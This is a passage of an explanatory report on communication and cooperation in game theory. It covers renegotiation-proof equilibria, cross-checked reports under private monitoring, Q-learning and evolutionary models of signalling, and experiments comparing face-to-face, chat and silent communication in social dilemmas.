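Above 0.35, cooperation is an equilibrium whether or not the players can talk. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, note that communication does not change the set of equilibrium payoffs if players observe each other's actions perfectly and, when silent, can coordinate on a public random event such as a coin toss. Talk can only help them choose among equilibria that already exist.

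How convincing a message must be depends on δ. Suppose A expects B to either play grim trigger or always defect. If B always defects, A loses 17 points in the first round by trying to cooperate. If B plays grim trigger and δ = 0.8, A earns 45 points more by cooperating than by defecting. A should therefore cooperate if it thinks B plays grim trigger with a probability above 17/62, or about 27%. At δ = 0.5 the gain is only 6 points and the threshold rises to about 74%, so a vague assurance may be enough to persuade A in a long relationship but not in a short one.

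Farrell and Rabin apply their tests to a proposal of this kind between two competing firms: "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They read it as an offer to play a trigger strategy. The offer is self-committing, because grim trigger is a best reply to grim trigger, but it is not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to accept. It would become self-signalling if cheating were punished severely enough to wipe out the first-round gain. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.8, the punishment would have to hold the cheater below 12 points a round, which is impossible because the cheater can guarantee itself 17.

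### Threats that both sides want to call off

A threat deters only if the listener expects the speaker to carry it out. Suppose δ is 0.8 and both players have agreed to cooperate at first and then copy each other's previous move. B defects once. If A retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and A gets 37, 0, 37, 0 and so on, for an expected total of about 103. If A cooperates instead, both cooperate from then on and A expects 150. A would rather not retaliate, so B has no reason to fear the threat.

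The threat in grim trigger is more credible. Once A expects B to defect in every remaining round, A gets 17 a round by defecting and nothing by cooperating. The same is true of B, so neither would gain by being the only one to stop punishing. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out that the two players might agree to abandon the punishment. After B defects, each expects 85 points from the remaining punishment and 150 from returning to cooperation. Either can propose that they overlook the defection, and both gain if the other agrees. But if B can count on this agreement, it can defect for the extra 7 points whenever it likes. Farrell and Maskin think it inconsistent to assume that players will agree on a good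 equilibrium at the start but fail to do so after a defection. A channel that helps players agree to cooperate can therefore also remove the threat that sustains cooperation.

They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation that both like less than some other situation the same agreement could lead to. Always defecting passes trivially, because nothing ever changes. Cooperation can pass too if the punishment hurts only the offender. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the offender can cooperate for a while as the victim defects, after which both return to cooperation. With one round of this penance and δ = 0.8, the totals are as follows:

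1. B expects 150 if it never defects. If it defects and then does penance, it expects 37 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 150 = 133, so it has no reason to start.
2. If it has defected anyway, doing penance is worth 0 + 0.8 × 150 = 120. Refusing would bring 17 points now and the same penance a round later, for a total of 113, so B prefers to get it over with.
3. A expects 37 + 0.8 × 150 = 157 from the penance and only 150 from forgiving B at once, so A will turn down any request to skip it.

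This agreement requires a longer expected relationship than grim trigger does, since B will accept the penance only if δ is at least 17/30, or about 0.57, compared with 0.35. It also shows that a conciliatory message is compatible with deterrence if B offers to cooperate first while A defects, because B then ends the conflict but is still punished for starting it. If B merely proposes that both resume cooperation immediately, and A can be expected to agree, B goes unpunished for defecting.

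Farrell and Maskin found that, for sufficiently patient players, this kind of punishment can support every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players do better than they could guarantee for themselves. In some other games, fewer outcomes can be supported. Two firms that compete on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets almost a third of it. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors where both players lose if they make the same choice, the chance to renegotiate rules out everything except repeating the one-round equilibrium. However, according to *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989), in almost all two-player games with finitely many actions, patient players have an efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof.

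Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The penance agreement above doesn't depend on that proof, since its totals can be checked directly. The definition of weak renegotiation-proofness is a bigger difficulty, because it compares an agreement only with itself, and the players might prefer to switch to a different agreement. Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger version that allows for this, but in some games no agreement satisfies it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the treatment of renegotiation as a longstanding challenge for the theory.

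### Reports about what happened

Penance also requires the players to agree about who defected. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) uses secret price cuts as its leading example of a relationship in which they may not agree. A firm sees its own sales but not its rival's discounts, so when its sales fall, it can't tell whether the rival cut prices or demand was weak. The rival doesn't see those sales, so if the firm responds to a bad month by cutting its own price, the rival can't tell whether this is punishment or cheating.

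Unverified reports can help here, because the players can compare them. Suppose that two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.8 and learn their earnings only at the end. After each round, each player privately sees a green or a red light, and the two colours are equally likely whatever the players do. The two lights match 95% of the time if both players cooperated and half the time if either defected.

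Without communication, the players can't sustain any cooperation. B's light is red half the time whether or not A defects, so B can't detect a defection and punish it. A therefore gains by defecting in every round, as does B, and each has an expected score of 85 points.

Now let both players report their colours at the same moment after every round. They agree to continue cooperating if the reports match and to defect forever if they don't. Let *V* be what each expects from this agreement. Then

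*V* = 30 + 0.8 × (0.95*V* + 0.05 × 85), which gives *V* ≈ 139.

A player who defects gets 37 in that round, but the reports then match only half the time, so its expected total falls to about 127. Lying about the colour doesn't help, because after a defection the chance of a match is one half whatever the player reports, and after cooperation a false report matches only 5% of the time. Here, both players cooperate and tell the truth in an equilibrium that wouldn't exist without communication, even though neither can verify the other's reports.

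Awaya and Krishna prove a general version of this result. When each player's own signals reveal little about what the others did, the payoffs players can reach without talking stay close to those of a single round. Cross-checked reports can bring payoffs close to full efficiency if the signals are strongly correlated when everyone cooperates and less so when someone deviates. This drop in correlation is essential, and talk may not help if a deviation makes the signals more alike. They argue that the drop occurs in many real settings. For example, two experts who both study a question carefully tend to reach similar findings, and they agree less often if one is guessing. In earlier work (2016), Awaya and Krishna found the same pattern in the sales of two firms that set prices for customers with varying search costs.

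Relying on reports also lowers payoffs. In the example with the lights, honest players still disagree 5% of the time and then punish each other without cause, so each expects 139 points instead of 150. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, showed that players can reduce such losses by waiting before they reveal what they saw. He found that three or more sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the single-round game. With two players, they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

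Compte's result and a similar one by Matsushima and Kandori show that talk is sufficient for cooperation among very patient players, but not whether it is necessary. According to Awaya and Krishna, Takuo Sugaya later found that it generally isn't, because players who care enough about the future can communicate through their actions and sustain the same range of outcomes in silence. Awaya and Krishna instead hold patience fixed and make the monitoring worse, so their result applies to players who expect the relationship to end before they could work out from actions alone what had happened.

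## Models of how learning agents come to use messages

Equilibrium analysis alone doesn't explain how players whose symbols have no agreed meaning would reach an informative equilibrium, or whether they would stay there. Simple models of learning address both questions. In some, a program adjusts its messages based on the rewards it receives, and in others, successful strategies spread through a population.

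### A sender that learns by reward

Calvano and colleagues model a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts and sees what the hosts then charge. They use Crawford and Sobel's game, but restrict the state θ to *K* evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and allow *K* possible messages.

The sender is a tabular Q-learner, a program that keeps a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(θ, *m*) is its estimate of the payoff from sending message *m* in state θ. After each round it changes only the entry it has just used:

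*Q*(θ, *m*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(θ, *m*) + α*u*

Here *u* is the payoff it received and α is the learning rate. If the entry was −0.04, the payoff was −0.01 and α is 0.05, the new entry is −0.0385.

The program mostly sends messages with high estimates, but it also explores. It chooses each message with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(θ, *m*)/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two messages have estimates of −0.01 and −0.02, the program sends the better one only about 10% more often than the other at a temperature of 0.1, but about 22,000 times as often at 0.001. The temperature falls during training. The program also picks a message completely at random with a small probability ε, which never falls to zero.

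The receiver knows how likely the sender currently is to send each message in each state, and responds to a message with the average of the states that could have produced it. It can't tell whether a message was an experiment. It cares only about the current round, so it never tries to train the sender.

### When both want the same action

With no bias, babbling is still an equilibrium, but learning leads the sender away from it. Suppose the sender uses every message equally often in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. By chance, the sender then starts using one message slightly more often in state 0.2, and the receiver responds to that message with 0.49. The sender's loss from using it falls from 0.09 to 0.0841 in state 0.2 and rises from 0.09 to 0.0961 in state 0.8. The sender therefore uses the message more in low states and less in high ones, which lowers the receiver's response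 further.

Calvano and colleagues proved that if learning settles and the remaining exploration is small enough, the outcome must be highly informative. States that share a message must be next to each other, and the middle state must have messages of its own. Neighbouring groups of states can differ in size by at most one, because a sender at the edge of the larger group would otherwise gain by switching to the smaller group's message.

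With 21 states, the least informative arrangement that meets these conditions has groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 states. The receiver's expected loss is then about 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so the two parties get 98% of what full honesty would gain them. This guaranteed share approaches 100% as the grid gets finer. In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the sender ended with between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain. Runs that started from complete honesty ended slightly higher, but the sender did not stay completely honest in any of them.

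Exploration causes this loss of honesty. If a sender is otherwise honest but picks a random message with probability ε, the receiver responds to the message for state θ with (1 − ε)θ + ε/2, which is closer to the middle than θ. At ε = 0.2, for example, the message for state 0.1 leads to an action of 0.18, while the message for state 0 leads to an action of 0.1. A sender in state 0.1 therefore does better by exaggerating and sending the message for state 0. The two states then share a message, and the receiver can no longer tell them apart.

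On the 21-state grid, exaggeration benefits the sender in some states whenever ε is above about 5%. The simulations used an ε of only 0.1%, but the high starting temperature made the early messages almost random. The sender could learn during this period to group the extreme states together and keep doing so afterwards. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always abandoned these groupings and became fully honest.

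### When the sender wants a higher action

However, Calvano and colleagues proved that once the sender's bias exceeds half a grid step (0.025 with 21 states), learning can't settle on any equilibrium of the original game, at least when the remaining exploration is small.

The problem comes from idle messages, which the sender uses only when it experiments. Since it is equally likely to experiment in every state, an idle message carries no information and the receiver responds to it with 0.5. In the two-interval equilibrium for a bias of 0.1, the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender in state 0.4 wants an action of 0.5. The message "high" gets it 0.65, but an idle message gets it 0.5, so it starts using the idle message and the equilibrium breaks down. An equilibrium with no idle messages must use several messages interchangeably for the same group of states. Such an equilibrium doesn't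 last either, because learning amplifies any small difference in how the sender uses those messages.

In the simulations, the sender grouped the highest states together permanently. Below a cutoff, its messages kept changing in a cycle:

1. Most states have a message that largely identifies them, so the receiver's response is close to the true state.
2. The sender wants a higher action than this, so in each state it learns to use a message that belongs to a higher one.
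3. As lower states adopt a message, the receiver lowers its response. The sender then abandons that message in the higher state and moves to one further up.
4. Eventually the sender stops using the lowest state's original message except in experiments, and the receiver's response to it drifts towards 0.5.
5. In states somewhat below the middle, 0.5 is close to what the sender wants. It adopts the idle message there, which separates these states from the lower ones that had copied them, and the inflation continues.

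Messages keep changing their meaning, but at any given time they reveal a lot to a receiver who knows the current code. Both parties earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the original game, because the sender changes its table one entry at a time and can't exploit the receiver's trust all at once. This gradual change works like a partial commitment to honesty, which would benefit both parties if the sender could make it. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a platform might therefore gain by letting such a program make its recommendations. They proved that learning doesn't settle, but they showed the cycle and the higher payoffs only in simulations.

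### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, gave the receiver a table as well, so that it estimated the payoff from each action after each message without knowing the sender's strategy. There were six states, six messages and eleven actions, and the pair played until their behaviour stopped changing, usually within a million rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and behaviour settled in all of them, mostly at an equilibrium.

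| Bias | Equilibria in the six-state game | Where learning led |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | full honesty and many others | full honesty |
| Up to 0.1 | full honesty and many others | less informative equilibria as the bias grows |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | several, none fully honest | the best or the second-best |
| Above 0.3 | babbling only | babbling |

Full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1 because the states are 0.2 apart and exaggerating by one step would overshoot what the sender wants. But the learners moved away from full honesty at much smaller biases. They tended to drop to a less informative equilibrium when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two, even though the receiver would have been better off staying. Condorelli and Furlan caution against assuming, as economists often do, that the parties will reach the equilibrium that is best for both.

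The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a biased sender's language settles, and neither tests why. The way each model handles unused messages probably explains much of the difference. In Calvano and colleagues' model, exploration never stops and the receiver always interprets an unused message as uninformative, so some sender will want to use it. In Condorelli and Furlan's model, exploration fades. Once a message stops arriving, the receiver stops updating its response to it, and that response can remain one the sender doesn't want in any state. When Condorelli and Furlan provided nine messages for six states, the sender learned to avoid the surplus ones.

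When the states were equally likely, these programs never conveyed more information than the best equilibrium allows, so they didn't reproduce the overcommunication that Cai and Wang found in people. When low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

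### The secret handshake

Signals can also become useful in a population where no individual learns. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) imagined a population stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, and a mutant that sends a signal nobody else uses, which Robson called a secret handshake. Sending the signal does not itself reduce fitness. The mutant plays for the better outcome with anyone who sends the same signal and otherwise behaves like everyone else.

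In the Stag Hunt used earlier, a population of rabbit hunters earns 7 each. Mutants who always hunt stag, regardless of their partner's signal, do worse than the rabbit hunters unless they make up more than 7/8 of the population. Mutants with a handshake earn 7 against rabbit hunters and 9 against each other, so at a share of *q* they average 7 + 2*q* and can spread from any starting share. Mimics who copy the signal but hunt rabbits earn only 8 against a stag hunter, so they can't displace the handshake mutants.

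*An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (Sobel and Kim, 1995) studies a rule that makes such changes even easier. A new strategy can enter the population if it does at least as well as the current worst performer. Responses to a signal that nobody sends don't affect anyone's payoff, so under this rule they can change by chance before the first mutant uses the signal.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mimicry pays. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, studied this case with a signal that has a cost. Ignoring the cost for the moment, the payoffs used earlier in the report give this sequence:

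1. **Invasion.** Everyone defects and earns 17. A share *h* of the population adopts the handshake, cooperates with others who use it and defects against everyone else. They average 17 + 13*h*, so they spread.
2. **Mimicry.** A share *m* sends the signal but always defects. Mimics earn 37 from each handshaker they meet and average 17 + 20*h*. Handshakers now get nothing when they meet a mimic, and their average falls to 17 + 13*h* − 17*m*.
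3. **Collapse.** Mimics always earn more than handshakers. Once there are more than about 76 mimics for every 100 handshakers, the handshakers earn less than even the silent defectors. They die out, and everyone earns 17 again.

After the collapse, cooperation restarts more easily if sending the signal slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Mimics then lose payoff by sending a signal that no longer benefits them, so silent defectors replace them and a new group can use the old handshake. If sending the signal doesn't lower the payoff, silent defectors have no such advantage and can return only by chance. Wiseman and Yilankaya showed that handshakers can invade a population of defectors, and that imitators can invade a population of handshakers. They found that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time in the limit as mutations become very rare.

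*Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) models signals and cooperation as evolving together. The number of available signals should matter in such a model, because if cooperation collapses after defectors copy the signal cooperators use to recognize each other, cooperators can start again with a different signal.

### Cheap talk between neighbours

Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, studied a two-stage game in which players first signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent, then cooperate or defect. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, added random exploration to this model. Their 2,500 agents each play with about four neighbours on a network, whereas in the handshake example anyone can meet anyone.

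A strategy specifies whether an agent signals, what it does when its partner signals and what it does when its partner is silent, which gives eight strategies. At each update, an agent usually compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and is likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more. With probability μ, it instead adopts one of the eight strategies at random.

The second stage is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator loses points to give its partner a larger benefit. Agents also lose points for reasoning unless they follow one of two simple strategies: signal and always cooperate, or stay silent and always defect. The table shows the row agent's payoff for the four strategies that matter most for the dynamics, when mutual cooperation is worth 1 point, cooperating deducts 0.02 and reasoning deducts 0.1.

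| | Silent defector | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Silent exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defector | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Conditional cooperator (signals, cooperates with signallers) | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Unconditional cooperator (signals) | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Silent exploiter (cooperates only with the silent) | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

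When Song and colleagues started the simulation with silent defectors, conditional cooperators spread first. They form the outer edge of a cluster and refuse to cooperate with the defectors around it. Inside the cluster, unconditional cooperators do better because they avoid the penalty for reasoning. Silent exploiters then take advantage of the unconditional cooperators and, unlike silent defectors, cooperate with each other. Silent defectors then exploit the silent exploiters, and the cycle starts again.

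This cycle doesn't depend on mimics, who signal and then defect. When nobody cooperates, mimics earn 0.1 less than silent defectors because of the reasoning cost. Song and colleagues suggest that a moderate reasoning cost helps unconditional cooperators by suppressing such strategies. The cost also means that the signal isn't strictly cheap talk, since an agent that always defects incurs an extra cost of 0.1 per game if it begins to signal.

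Cooperation was highest when μ was about 0.001, both on a square grid and on two other networks where agents have similar numbers of neighbours. A lone conditional cooperator among defectors earns −0.4 from its four games. Under the model's copying rule, it has less than a 2% chance of being copied before it switches to defection. If it is copied, the resulting pair earn about 0.6 each, and the neighbouring defectors are almost certain to copy them. Each agent updates about once per step, and at μ = 0.001 a first pair should appear roughly every 180 steps. At μ = 0.00001 this would take about 18,000 steps, more than half the length of a simulation, and the population usually kept defecting.

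Too much exploration also hurt cooperation, because at μ = 0.01 and above, random strategies broke up the clusters before they could grow. At the highest values of μ, the average cooperation rate rose again towards one half, but only because the agents were behaving almost at random.

The effect of exploration also depends on the network. If anyone can meet anyone, conditional cooperators in this example must make up more than 10% of the population to offset the reasoning cost, and Song and colleagues found that exploration helped very little. On networks with a few highly connected agents, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and adding exploration only reduced it. Exploration also stopped helping when the reasoning cost or the temptation to defect was high.

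### Why exploration blurs messages in one model and helps in another

Exploration works differently in the two models. Calvano and colleagues' sender experiments with single messages. The receiver can't tell these from the sender's other messages, so the experiments become part of what each message means. In Song and colleagues' model, an agent adopts a whole strategy and follows it until its next change, so a random change can introduce a conditional cooperator whose signals always match its actions.

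Agents that only copy their neighbours can never bring back a strategy that has died out, so a population of defectors can change only through exploration. The Q-learning sender, by contrast, always has every message available, and a tiny imbalance is enough to start the move away from babbling because the receiver immediately adjusts to it.

The results conflict less if we distinguish temporary exploration from exploration that never stops. Condorelli and Furlan found that learners who explored for longer came closer to the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues also got full honesty between agents with aligned interests by lowering the temperature slowly. Exploration helps these programs find a good code, but continuing to explore afterwards makes the code less precise. In the network model, very high exploration has a similar effect. Two of the four signalling strategies defect against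 another signaller, so a signal would no longer predict cooperation if agents chose strategies completely at random.

With a biased sender, more exploration isn't reliably better, even if it is temporary. The more slowly Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature, the worse the sender eventually did. A designer who doesn't know whether the program's goals match its users' goals therefore can't choose one exploration schedule that suits both cases.

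### Larger tables, richer messages and patient receivers

A table with 21 states and 21 messages has 441 entries, and the program learns each one separately. When Condorelli and Furlan increased the number of states to nine without allowing more exploration, behaviour became noisier because the program visited each entry less often. Neural networks can generalize from one state to similar ones, so the learning times and stability results for tables do not necessarily apply to these networks.

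The set of messages is also fixed in advance. Song and colleagues' agents can only signal or stay silent, so they can't make a conditional promise, threaten a partner or apologize. Calvano and colleagues tested messages with a natural meaning, by slightly penalizing departures from that meaning or by adding receivers who take messages literally. The same patterns appeared, and the sender adopted the natural vocabulary. But it only chose among labels for a single number, and couldn't explain itself the way the sender does in Farrell and Gibbons's unexpected speech.

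None of the agents plans ahead. Condorelli and Furlan gave theirs no memory of past rounds, to represent strangers meeting in a large population, so reputation and the threat to stop listening play no part in their results. Calvano and colleagues' proofs also cover a receiver that has to learn, if it learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that if the sender values future payoffs, a patient receiver could eventually train it to report as the receiver prefers by penalizing unwanted messages. They expect less informative messages if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender, because the sender would be adjusting to outdated responses and might exaggerate more and more until communication collapsed into babbling.

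## Experiments on what people can see and hear of each other

The agents in these models exchange only symbols. People also reveal information through their faces and voices, and experimenters have removed these cues one at a time to find out which affect cooperation.

In 1970, the psychologist Harvey Wichman had pairs of people play 70 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some pairs could neither see nor hear each other, some could only see each other, some could only hear each other, and the rest could do both. Pairs who could only see each other cooperated only slightly more than pairs who could do neither. Pairs who could both see and hear each other cooperated most over the whole game, but by the last ten rounds the pairs who could only hear each other had reached the same high level.

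Seeing each other's faces therefore seems to have helped talking pairs cooperate sooner, but not more in the end. Perhaps players who couldn't see their partner took longer to trust what they heard, but no longer needed to see a face once they had a record of the partner's choices. Wichman's explanation was that defecting seems less compelling to people who feel they can influence the other player. The pairs who could hear each other got both words and tone of voice, so his results don't show which mattered.

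### Meeting in silence

Bohnet and Frey (1999), in *The sound of silence in prisoner's dilemma and dictator games*, found that people became more generous after identifying each other in silence. This happened both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in dictator games, where one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money. A recipient in a dictator game can't return the favour, so Bohnet and Frey argued that people weren't only hoping for something back. They thought that seeing the other person reduces social distance, because it is harder to take advantage of someone whose face you have seen.

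Another possible reason is that people who have seen each other may meet again, and someone who defected might then have to face an angry classmate. *The sources of the communication gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment at the University of Amsterdam designed to remove this difference. Pairs of students played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each earned 8 euros if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 12 and the other player nothing. Every pair met in silence for ten seconds, some before choosing and others only afterwards, so everyone knew that their partner would see them.

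Of the students who met before choosing, 24% cooperated, compared with 21% of those who chose before meeting. He and his colleagues concluded that social distance had no effect and that concern for reputation explains Bohnet and Frey's result. The first conclusion is a little too strong. With 74 students in one condition and 56 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points, and ten seconds is a short time to start caring about a stranger.

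Keeping the meetings silent also proved difficult. The cooperative choice was labelled X, and in the early sessions some students made an X with their hands. He and colleagues excluded these pairs, as well as some pairs who had talked, exchanged identity cards as a guarantee or were already friends. Including all the excluded pairs raises cooperation after a silent meeting from 24% to 33%.

### Adding sound and pictures to talk

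Most research on communication media uses public-goods games, which extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups. Each member decides how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone equally. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by contributing nothing (free-riding).

Brosig-Koch, Weimann and Ockenfels (2003), in *The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation*, ran seven public goods experiments that differed only in how people could communicate before playing. Some groups talked around a table, and others had sound, pictures or both, one-way or two-way. Bershadskyy, Othman and Saxen (2019), in *Predicting Free-riding in a Public Goods Game*, report that a ten-second look at the other members did not significantly increase contributions, while conversations around a table or by video increased them most. Groups in those two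 conditions contributed everything until the final rounds.

People said very similar things across the media, but the level and stability of cooperation differed, so the words alone don't explain the results. He and colleagues read the study as showing that talk helped only when group members could see each other while talking. This seems to conflict with Wichman's finding that pairs who could only hear each other eventually caught up, but those pairs took many rounds to do so. It may also be harder in a group of four to tell by ear whether everyone has agreed.

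Seeing other people can have a larger effect on cooperation when participants also learn what each person did. *Identification of individuals and groups in a public goods experiment* confirmed that individuals cooperate more when the experimenter reveals contributors' identities. This effect has more to do with monitoring than with reading faces. When groups made the decisions, identification had only a small and temporary effect, whether the members of each group had talked face to face or by chat. Members of a group can blame each other for a low contribution, which an identified individual can't do.

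### Chat rooms and bare numbers

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, removed faces and voices. Students at Brown University played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, a student had 10 experimental dollars and chose how many to put in a group account. Every dollar in the account paid 0.40 to each of the four members, so contributing a dollar cost the contributor 0.60 and earned the other three 1.20 in total. Each student earned 16 if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed. If one student kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that student earned 22 and the others earned 12 each.

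Some groups talked face to face for five minutes before the first round. Others used an anonymous chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. A third set could exchange only numbers. Before every round, each member in these groups entered a possible contribution, saw what the others had entered and could revise it until time ran out. They then made their real decisions on a new screen.

| | Average contribution | First round | Last round | Average earnings |
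|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 4.75 | 6.29 | 1.94 | 12.85 |
| Numbers only | 4.68 | 6.57 | 1.95 | 12.89 |
| Chat room | 8.14 | 9.33 | 5.21 | 14.88 |
| Face to face | 9.62 | 10.00 | 7.81 | 15.77 |

Chat raised contributions about 70% as much as face-to-face talk did, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. But chat groups had three conversations, while face-to-face groups had one. Contributions in the chat groups fell to 7.75 by round 3, rose to 9.42 after the second chat, fell to 6.92 by round 6 and rose to 9.00 after the third. Face-to-face groups stayed above 9 through round 9 without talking again. The averages may therefore understate how much longer an agreement lasts when people make it in person. Face-to-face groups also knew who their members were, so their advantage need not come from facial expressions or tone of voice.

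Bochet and colleagues ran a second version in which students could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions. With this option, chat groups contributed 9.59 on average and face-to-face groups 9.77. Groups that exchanged only numbers contributed 6.72, about the same as groups that could punish but not communicate (6.93).

### Why words worked and numbers didn't

If everyone cared only about money, chat should have failed too, because neither "let's all put in 10" nor the number 10 is self-committing or self-signalling. The difference must come from how people understand and respond to words.

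An announced 10 could be a prediction, a proposal or a promise, and the instructions described it only as a "possible assignment". Students couldn't use numbers to explain that everyone would earn 16 if they all contributed fully, to say that they would contribute if the others did, or to ask for or accept a commitment. They could do all of this in the chat room, so a member who understood the game could teach the others. About a quarter of the substantive messages there discussed the best strategy. The numbers were also easy to discount, because students could compare the announced amounts with the actual contributions after every round.

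Bochet and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. Other experiments suggest that messages need to contain more than an intended action. In a study by Cason and Mui (2015), as described by He and colleagues, two people had to challenge a leader together to stop the leader from exploiting one of them. Free-form messages were critical to their success, and messages that stated only an intended choice were not enough.

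The subject of the conversation also matters. In a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 35% of people cooperated after discussing something unrelated to the game, compared with 27% of those who had not communicated. Bicchieri and Lev-On (2011) varied the medium and the topic in a trust game, where one person sends money, the amount grows in transit, and the other person decides how much to send back. Talking about the game increased trust equally online and face to face, and irrelevant talk had a much smaller effect in both media. In a 2009 study by Fiedler and Haruvy in the virtual world Second Life, however, irrelevant chat greatly increased the amounts people sent.

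### Pooled results

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation, each measured in standard deviations so that games with different scales could be compared. The average effect was large, at 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, which correspond to about 89% and 68%.

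Communication helped more in larger groups. Balliet found no statistically significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it, although in the chat groups at Brown a later conversation could restore an agreement that had begun to fail.

The gap between 1.21 and 0.46 comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in their games, participants and time for discussion. "Written messages" can mean anything from a few words on a card to a long conversation, so the average for writing may understate the effect of unrestricted chat.

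A much larger review, *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), covered six decades of research on Prisoner's Dilemmas and public-goods games, with 229,528 participants in its main comparison across studies. It examined nine features of these games and found that communication and sanctions (both rewards and punishments) increased cooperation the most. Cooperation was not associated with whether the experimenters paid participants or whether people chose in turn or at the same time.

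### When online talk works as well

By 2015, many students had spent years typing to their friends. *Facebook-to-Facebook* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2015) tested whether this experience had closed the gap between face-to-face and online communication. Participants, all of whom had Facebook accounts, played ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four. They then joined new groups, communicated for ten minutes and played ten more rounds. Some groups talked around a table, some used a Facebook group that showed names and profile pictures, and some used anonymous chat.

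| | Groups | Average contribution before (out of 10) | Average contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 6 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Anonymous chat | 7 | 4.97 | 9.22 |
| Facebook | 8 | 3.49 | 9.14 |
| Face to face | 10 | 3.85 | 9.89 |

The differences between the three media were not statistically significant. Of the 25 groups that communicated, 23 agreed to contribute everything and, apart from occasional lapses, did so until the second-to-last round. One Facebook group never discussed the game and did not contribute fully. One chat group agreed to contribute fully but did not do so.

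The trust game gave similar results. Each sender had 10 dollars, and the experimenters tripled whatever the sender passed on. After talking, senders passed on an average of 9.17 dollars face to face, 8.42 on Facebook and 9.83 in anonymous chat, compared with 6.17 without communication. Receivers returned about the same share as before, so communication increased trust without making people more trustworthy. Face-to-face groups exchanged about 121 messages each and Facebook groups only 35, but a larger share of the Facebook messages concerned the game.

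Abatayo and colleagues suggest that young American adults have become as good at reducing social distance online as in person. In a 1996 experiment by Rocco and Warglien, however, people typed over one another instead of reading and replying, and electronic messages were far less effective than meeting in person.

But Abatayo and colleagues didn't compare experienced users with inexperienced ones, and their experiment differs from the one at Brown in several ways that favour chat. The participants had already seen contributions fail for ten rounds, so they may have needed little persuading. They had ten minutes to talk, and each token contributed returned 2 to the group instead of 1.6. So many groups contributed everything that one medium could do only slightly better than another, and comparing ten groups with seven or eight can miss a moderate difference. The results show that text can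 be enough to sustain nearly full cooperation in favourable conditions, but not that it works as well as a meeting when cooperation is harder.

### How talk changes what people expect

He and colleagues also tried to work out why talking in person has such a large effect. Besides the two silent conditions, they ran two in which pairs talked for two minutes before choosing. In one, students could say anything. In the other, they could discuss the game, fairness or their studies, but could not make any statement that would become a lie if they later chose a particular action, such as "I promise to choose X", even if they meant it.

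After meeting their partner and making their own choice, students estimated the chance that the partner would cooperate. The last column shows how much higher these estimates were for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected.

| | Cooperated | Both cooperated | Average estimate | Difference in estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent meeting after choosing | 21% | 4% | 34% | 6 |
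| Silent meeting before choosing | 24% | 8% | 37% | 2 |
| Talk without promises | 43% | 22% | 55% | 16 |
| Unrestricted talk | 77% | 68% | 70% | 37 |

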